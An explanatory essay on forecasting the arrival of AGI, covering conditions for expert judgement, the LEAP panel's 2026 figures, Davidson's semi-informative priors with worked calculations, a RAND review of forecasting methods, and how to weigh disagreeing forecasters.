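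Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test is positive, because infections have early signs and the nurses have seen many sick babies. In a 1992 review, James Shanteau found that livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts had real expertise, but that experienced stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. Philip Tetlock studied political experts for years and found that their long-range forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the experts. They point out that nobody can say how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, though it would have been very different.

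Forecasts of AI do better or worse on these conditions depending on how far ahead they look:

| What helps experts judge well | Next year's AI test scores | The year machines learn as people do |
|---|---|---|
| Quick feedback | Results arrive within months | None until it happens or a deadline passes |
| Many similar cases | Dozens of models and tests | A single event that hasn't happened |
| Known causes | Partly known, since scores have followed trends in computing power and data | Disputed, since forecasters disagree about what is missing |

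Armstrong and Sotala compared AI forecasting with a longer list of such conditions and found only one clearly in its favour, that people expect some errors. They advise forecasters to break the problem into parts and practise on related questions that do give feedback. The LEAP panel's short-range questions provide some of this feedback. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that by late 2025 AI's test results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. Several months later, the panel underestimated METR's time horizons.

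Skill at one kind of judgement also doesn't guarantee skill at a related one. Weather forecasters, for example, predict temperature and rain better than hail. Similarly, an AI researcher may know exactly why a model failed to train but have no special insight into what AI will be able to do in 2050.

Forecasters also cannot rely on how sure they feel. Kahneman and Klein note that confidence often comes from how well the evidence fits together, so flimsy, repetitive evidence makes people too sure. This is a risk for Kokotajlo's group, whose separate estimates partly share the same data from Anthropic, and for a sceptic who has heard many times about failed predictions about AI. An earlier MIRI article quotes the advice that a gut feeling about when AI will be created "is probably wrong".

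A forecast can even help bring about what it predicts. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them. AI forecasts could have a similar but milder effect. Optimistic ones attract money and talent, which may bring the date forward, while pessimistic ones may put investors off. So if AGI did arrive in 2030, that wouldn't be conclusive evidence that the people who predicted it had understood the technology better.

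### What "around 2050" means

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel two separate questions in spring 2026: how likely AGI was before 2100, and when it would come if it did. The median expert's answers were 80% and 2050. To find the overall chance by a given year, you multiply the two probabilities:

| By | Chance, assuming AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
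| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The forecast therefore gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 20% for each of the next three periods in the table, and 20% for after 2100 or never. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance in the middle column reaches 62.5%, halfway between its values for 2050 and 2065. So the year of even odds is about 2057, seven years later than the date people usually quote.

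These figures are approximate, because each median may come from a different person. Suppose the panel had three members:

| Panellist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Third | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the panellists' own overall estimates is 30%. Multiplying the medians gives the right answer if the panellists who think AGI most likely also expect it soonest. That seems plausible, but there are bound to be exceptions.

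Even so, a typical long forecast leaves a real chance of early arrival. If AGI came in 2035, someone who had given it a 20% chance by 2039 would have reason to reconsider, but events with a 20% chance happen often. Someone who had been certain that it would take more than fifty years would have been wrong. That certainty also conflicts with the panel's forecast, which implies about a two-thirds chance of AGI by 2076, fifty years from now, if we draw a straight line between its figures for 2065 and 2100.

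Confident forecasts of fifty years have gone badly wrong. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky recalls that people put both powered flight and nuclear weapons fifty years away only two years before they arrived. These forecasts are famous because the technology came much sooner than predicted, and we hear less about fifty-year forecasts that proved right. Yudkowsky also notes that others had expected both technologies decades too soon.

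Forecasts from people known for short timelines can be just as wide. According to *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay by Toby Ord, Kokotajlo's forecast at the time peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all mental work by then. His median was 2030, and he gave more than a 10% chance to dates after 2050. He and the median LEAP expert disagreed strongly about the odds, but neither would have been astonished by AGI in 2035 or 2055.

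### A forecast without a theory of AI

One way to forecast AGI is to ignore nearly everything we know about AI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the first Dartmouth workshop. Each year this person hears how much effort has gone into AI research and that AGI still hasn't arrived. Davidson asks how likely this person should think AGI is in the years ahead.

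The simplest version treats every year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed handling such cases as if you had already seen one success and one failure. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years without success. Adding the two imaginary trials makes one success in 66, so the chance of success in 2021 is 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 is about 20%.

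But Laplace's rule would also have told the people at the 1956 workshop to expect AGI within a year with a probability of 50%, and within ten years with a probability of 91%. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the starting chance:

chance of success next year = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/*N* is the chance of success in the first year, *n* is the number of failed years so far, and *v* sets how slowly failure lowers the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example that starts at 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1 in 200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if *v* is 10. Davidson mostly uses a *v* of 1.

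Davidson's preferred starting chance is 1 in 300. He bases it loosely on several comparisons, including how long it took scientists to achieve other ambitious goals. If AGI doesn't arrive before the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years, and the calculation runs:

1. The chance for 2027 is 1 / (300 + 70), or 1 in 370.
2. The chance of failure is 369/370 in 2027, 370/371 in 2028, and so on up to 392/393 in 2050.
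3. When you multiply these fractions together, almost everything cancels and leaves 369/393, or 94%.
4. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 6%.

The answer depends heavily on the starting chance:

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 25% | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 17% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 6% |

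Davidson's overall estimates were higher, at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Besides calendar years, he counted growth in the number of researchers and in computing power as trials. Both were growing quickly, so the coming years would contain more trials than earlier ones. He also assigned some probability to AGI being impossible. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18% by 2036.

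The method is most useful for answering people who cite AI's long record of failure. If the yearly chance of achieving AGI starts at 1 in 300, seventy years of failure lower it only to 1 in 370. Someone who thinks AGI is extremely unlikely in the next decade therefore needs another reason, such as a belief that it was always going to take many centuries.

The main objection to the method is that it excludes evidence about how close AI is to human ability, which Davidson acknowledges some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 it probably makes them too low, because the person in isolation hasn't heard that AI can master unfamiliar games or settle famous open problems in mathematics. The LEAP panel's 40% by 2050 is far above the 6% in the table, and most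 of the difference presumably comes from what its members know about AI.

Some critics reject the method altogether. One LessWrong reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argued that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" at AGI, let alone to give it a probability that affects all later ones. Davidson agrees that research isn't a series of identical trials, and he also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances of AGI in the early years, but after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of those from his original model. This answers the objection to the model's structure, but doesn't explain where the first trial's probability comes from.

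### Why better methods haven't settled the matter

RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). It found that none of these methods has a record of past AGI forecasts, right or wrong, that would show whose probabilities to trust. Forecasters who are well calibrated on precise, short-term questions may not be on a vague and distant one. AI researchers know the technology but aren't trained in forecasting, while superforecasters can forecast but lack expertise in the technology, and nobody has evidence about how much weight to give each group.

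The tests that forecasters use to track progress also become less useful over time. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts around 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and soon so many models scored in the high 80s that their scores barely distinguished them. Some scores may also be inflated. When researchers hid one of the answer options from GPT-4, it guessed the option correctly 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions during training.

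The review rates specific dates as a weak signal but places much more confidence in the general shift towards earlier dates, because surveys, markets and models have all moved that way. It warns, however, that forecasters share friends, employers and incentives, so they may also share errors. A shift across several methods is weaker evidence if the same people are behind them or if they are all reacting to the same news.

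RAND also experimented with its own methods, using language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to draft most of the review in late 2025. RAND's researchers planned, checked and revised the text. They corrected false references and overstated claims, and saw no sign that the models' errors had pushed the analysis in one direction. The review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, but its own first drafts came from the products of three such companies. Its main criticisms don't depend on trusting those products, since anyone can confirm that AGI forecasts have no track record.

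### Averaging the experts or backing an argument

Ord argues that because well-informed people disagree, nearly everyone should give weight to all their views and so have a very wide forecast. If someone as well informed as you disagrees with you, he says, they will be seeing more clearly than you about half the time. He suggests that simply blending the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be reasonable. His own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he kept the same median but said he couldn't rule out such AI arriving within nine months.

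Giving weight to other people's views can widen a forecast in both directions. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Broad Timelines* said that doing so had moved their median later but also raised the probability they gave to a very early arrival.

Averaging has its own problems. The result depends on whom you include, so a panel of economists and policy researchers will give a different answer from a meeting of safety leaders. An average also counts people who copy one another as if each had thought the question through. Opinions also go out of date. The LEAP panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

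The alternative is to decide which argument is better and adopt its date. This works best when the argument leads to predictions that others can check. But people's dates may depend less on their arguments than they think. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, recalls conversations in which he seemed to change someone's mind about a point that supported their forecast, but the forecast rarely moved much. He suspected that the forecasts had never really been based on those points, and that the same might be true of his own. Armstrong and Sotala would give more weight to experts who make clear, checkable predictions and have a good record. But they think that when experts disagree strongly, we usually can't tell who is right.

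You can combine the two approaches by starting with an average and changing the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 and another gives it 5%. If you trust them equally, your own estimate is about 33%. Then something happens that the first forecaster had given a 40% chance and the second only 10%. Because the first had given it four times the probability, the first forecaster now gets four times the weight of the second, and your estimate for AGI by 2030 rises to 49%. Davidson uses the same rule to decide how much weight to give different versions of his model.

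The events of 2026 are some evidence for short timelines, though not overwhelming evidence. Forecasters with long timelines underestimated AI's progress in programming and mathematics, and in 2026 even Kokotajlo and his colleagues were surprised by how much AI seemed to be speeding up research. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues had expected faster progress in 2025 than there was, and people with long timelines have so far been right that judgement, physical work and learning on the job would lag behind.

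### Whether deep uncertainty survives 2026

In 2013 Muehlhauser held that nobody could be confident either that AI would come within 30 years or that it would take more than 100. In 2015 he still thought that we knew "very little", and he gave a 70% chance that machines able to do most human jobs would arrive in 10 to 120 years. He said this range was unstable, and that if asked again he might well answer 15 to 90 years.

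Muehlhauser did make one confident prediction in 2015, that such machines would not arrive within ten years, and he was right. He reasoned partly that AI still lacked many abilities and that nobody was close to supplying them. The most general system of the time couldn't even master every Atari 2600 game.

That reasoning is much weaker in 2026. AI has acquired many of the abilities it lacked in 2015, and even Erdil expects it to beat any game on Steam next year. It still lacks some important abilities, above all retaining what it learns on the job and judging open-ended work. But nobody has shown that these will take more than ten years, and AI now does part of the research. It is therefore no longer reasonable, as it was in 2015, to be confident that human-level AI is at least a decade away.

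Confidence in an early date isn't justified either. The strongest evidence for an early date comes from work that computers can check and from a company's partly secret data, and neither shows how hard the remaining problems are. If continual learning needs an idea that nobody has had, it could come next year or in thirty years. Muehlhauser's warning therefore still applies to both early and late forecasts, but the near end of a sensible range has moved from about ten years away to one or two. The far end has moved less, because the successes of 2026 are weak evidence of how long the hardest remaining ability will take. A median around 2050 is still defensible for someone who expects human and AI researchers to need two more decades to develop that ability.

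RAND's review names two developments that should make people with long timelines reconsider: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. At the pace METR reported in November, the tasks that the best models complete half the time would grow from one working week to two by March 2027. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research in August. Neither development has clearly happened yet, but both could within a year. If they do, anyone who still expects AGI around 2050 would need to explain which missing ability AI couldn't help to develop.
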